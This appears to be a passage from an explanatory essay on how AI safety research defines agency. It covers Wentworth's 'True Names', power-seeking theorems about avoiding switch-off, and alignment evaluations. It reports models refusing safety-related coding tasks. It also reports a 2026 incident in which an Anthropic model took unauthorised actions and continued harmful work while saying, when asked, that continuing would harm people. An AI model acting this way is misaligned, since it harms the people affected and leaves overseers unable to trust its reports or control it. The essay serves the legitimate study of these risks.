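The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a broader argument for formal definitions in *Why Agent Foundations?*. He starts from Goodhart's law, the idea that a proxy for what people value stops being a good proxy once somebody optimises for it. He retells a story about a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number it produced, and heavy lumps of steel when they rewarded it for weight.

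Training an AI system on human judgements of good and bad behaviour could go wrong in a similar way. If people sometimes approve of things that only look good, training favours looking good. Even if their judgements are perfect, the system may learn a goal that matches them during training but not in new situations. Both errors may be small at first, but Wentworth worries that a powerful system would optimise so hard that they became large.

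He thinks some mathematical definitions avoid this problem, and gives an example from security. Engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio, so they make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal one, but this isn't enough. Suppose the internal signal is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the device leaks its square. The correlation is zero, because the leak is the same for −1 as for 1. Yet an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows that the internal signal was 0.

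A better requirement is zero mutual information between the leak and the internal signals, which means that seeing the leak never changes the probability of any signal. In this example the leak carries about 0.92 bits, so the device fails. A device that passed would be safe from this kind of eavesdropping however clever the eavesdropper was. Wentworth calls a definition this robust the "True Name" of a concept. He wants such definitions for goals, optimisation and world models, partly so that researchers could inspect a trained system for goals that nobody intended.

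The concern clearly applies when people use a definition as a target. Suppose developers train a model until a detector no longer finds any unwanted goal pursuit. Training may have removed the unwanted goals, or it may have produced goals that the detector misses. The rougher the definition of a goal the detector uses, the more goals it could miss.

One reply is that people often succeed without formal definitions. Wentworth acknowledges that competition and reputation gave people good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets, and that one type of encryption was obviously secure before anyone could prove it. He answers that people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often with disastrous results. Without a formal definition, they might not discover a mistake about a powerful AI system until it was too late.

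Another reply is that many uses of a concept involve no strong optimisation against it. When a researcher describes the library agent as pursuing a goal, the agent isn't looking for ways to avoid fitting the description. Wentworth's argument therefore applies to training targets, detectors and rules that companies have reasons to get around, but much less to a definition that only helps people discuss a risk.

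A formal definition can also fail to fit what it was meant to describe. Wentworth gives an example in the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). Certain theorems are supposed to show that a system maximises expected utility if nobody can extract money from it through a series of trades. An ideal financial market meets this condition, so Wentworth looked for its utility function, but he found that economists had already shown that such a market may not have one.

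Two people sharing a pizza show how this is possible. One prefers mushroom and the other prefers pepperoni, and they accept a swap only if neither objects. They won't swap a mushroom pizza for a slightly larger pepperoni one, or a pepperoni pizza for a slightly larger mushroom one. If they had a single utility function, it would have to satisfy

mushroom ≥ larger pepperoni > pepperoni ≥ larger mushroom > mushroom

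which is impossible because mushroom would rank above itself. Yet nobody can exploit them through a series of swaps, since they never accept one that leaves either of them worse off. Someone who assumed that every unexploitable system was a single agent with a utility function would be precise and wrong.

By Wentworth's standard, a definition is a True Name when experiments and proofs both show that whatever fits it has the other properties people expect. Existing definitions of an agent don't yet meet this standard. The causal definition has a theorem, but only for perfectly rational agents. Maximum entropy goal-directedness can give its highest score to a mouse that has only memorised a route. Wentworth's argument is a good reason to look for better definitions, but it doesn't justify relying on the present ones under strong optimisation. The Alignment Forum's entry on *agent foundations*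 notes that some people believe alignment requires resolving such basic confusions first, while others prefer more practical approaches.

### Doing without the word "agent"

If neither loose nor formal definitions are fully satisfactory, researchers could avoid the question of what an agent is:

1. Each step of a safety argument uses some property narrower than agency.
2. Researchers can define and test that property without deciding what counts as an agent.
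3. So safety analysis can do without the word.

Some risk assessments already work roughly this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight claims, none of which is about whether a model is an agent. One claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about.

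A series of theorems about power takes the same approach in mathematics. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether it is sound to predict that intelligent systems will seek power, or whether the idea just comes from imagining machines as people. They studied a simplified world in which a system moves between states and a reward function assigns a reward to each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy would earn more reward over time.

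They define the power of a state as how well an optimal policy could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

- R(s) is the reward for being in state s. The formula subtracts it because the system didn't choose where it started.
- V*(s) is the most total reward that any policy could expect from s onwards.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. The fraction converts the total into an average per step.
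- E is the average over reward functions.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off system stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. A system that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10. More options give more power because the highest reward among them is higher on average.

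Turner and colleagues proved that in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Roughly, the symmetry requires one choice to lead to a copy of everything the other choice leads to, plus something extra. If a reward function makes the smaller set of options optimal, swapping some of its rewards produces one that makes the larger set optimal. Worlds in which someone can switch the system off often have this structure, because a system that is off has no further options.

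Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting with the video game Pac-Man. The player can let a ghost catch him now, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in every possible order gives six utility functions:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
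| 10 | 5 | 0 | Be caught |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Be caught |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survive |

Surviving is best in four of the six cases, even for a player with no instinct for self-preservation, because it leads to two outcomes while being caught leads to only one.

One objection is that trained systems don't follow optimal policies. They make mistakes and can't observe their whole environment. They also may not pursue the reward that developers used to train them, because reward changes a network during training but the finished network may generalise differently. Turner and colleagues left the extension to real trained systems for later work.

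Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a much weaker property, retargetability. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from being caught to surviving if rearranging any setting that leads to being caught can give one that leads to surviving. Their main theorem counts the rearrangements:

1. Take all the settings that make the procedure choose being caught.
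2. For each one, find n rearrangements that make it choose surviving instead.
3. Check that the procedure allows all these new settings and that no two of them are the same.
4. There must then be at least n times as many settings that lead to surviving as to being caught.

In the Pac-Man table, n is 2 because the ghost's utility can be swapped with either the cherry's or the apple's. Each of the two settings that favour being caught therefore produces two that favour surviving. The theorem also covers procedures that don't use utilities, such as a program that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses being caught only if the number is 1. This program survives for five of the six settings. The theorem doesn't apply to a program that always chooses being caught, because that program isn't retargetable.

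This answers the objection about optimality, but "most settings" doesn't mean "most systems that people will build", because developers don't choose goals by shuffling utilities at random. The theorem accounts for this by counting only permitted settings. If developers permitted only goals that rank switching off highest whenever a person asks for it, the rearrangements that rank it lower wouldn't count, and the theorem wouldn't predict that the system avoids being switched off. The result's application to real systems therefore depends on which goals training can produce. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, because a useful method can train a system for many different tasks.

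The theorem's generality also makes it weaker evidence of danger. A program that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random survives two times out of three, so it too tends to "seek power" in this technical sense. But it isn't trying to survive, and if someone blocked its way to the cherry, it wouldn't look for another route. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up, with the systems he worries about, which would work against people's efforts to stop them.

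To predict that kind of resistance, researchers need a further property, such as planning with a model of the world or adapting when actions have different effects. Definitions of agency try to capture these properties. Carlsmith considered stating his argument without agency, in terms of how training generalises to new situations, but thought it was strongest when it relied on something like agentic planning. Researchers can still drop the word "agent", which forces them to say which property they mean, but for active resistance they would mostly be replacing the word with its definition.

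### What different tasks need

Testing a model seems to require only a clear description of the behaviour being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models reliably follow intended goals by checking for one failure, sabotaging safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed cases, though two of the models often refused to help with safety-related tasks. The researchers had to decide what counted as sabotage, but could run the tests without settling whether a coding assistant is an agent.

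Testers also have to decide what counts as evidence of a goal. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July 2026 incident in simulation, using the Anthropic model responsible for most of the unauthorised actions. As the model was given more evidence that the people affected were real and had nothing to do with the test, it more often answered, when asked directly, that continuing would harm them, but it continued just as often when working on its task. Adding an explicit instruction not to go ahead stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

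If the testers had relied on the model's answers, they might have concluded that it would avoid harming people. Their experiment resembles the causal test, because they changed the information the model had about the effects of its actions and watched whether it adapted. The model responded much more to a direct prohibition than to evidence of harm. A loose question, such as whether the model "pursues its goal flexibly", wouldn't have revealed that difference.

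How exact a definition has to be therefore depends on the task, and on what happens if the definition is wrong:

| Task | What it needs from a definition | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting risky systems | A few words that people can apply quickly and that include too much rather than too little | A dangerous system escapes attention, or someone spends time examining a harmless one |
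| Writing a rule | A line that developers and officials will draw in the same place, such as a checklist | Companies design products to fall just outside the rule, or harmless software has to comply with it |
| Testing a model | A named goal and a decision about which behaviour counts as pursuing it | A model passes because the testers measured the wrong thing, such as its own account of what it would do |
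| Analysing incentives | A way to identify the decisions, the utilities and everything that the decisions respond to | An analyst wrongly concludes that a system has no reason to influence something, such as its users' opinions |
| Proving a guarantee | Exact conditions that the real system meets | The proof is valid but doesn't apply to the system that people are relying on |
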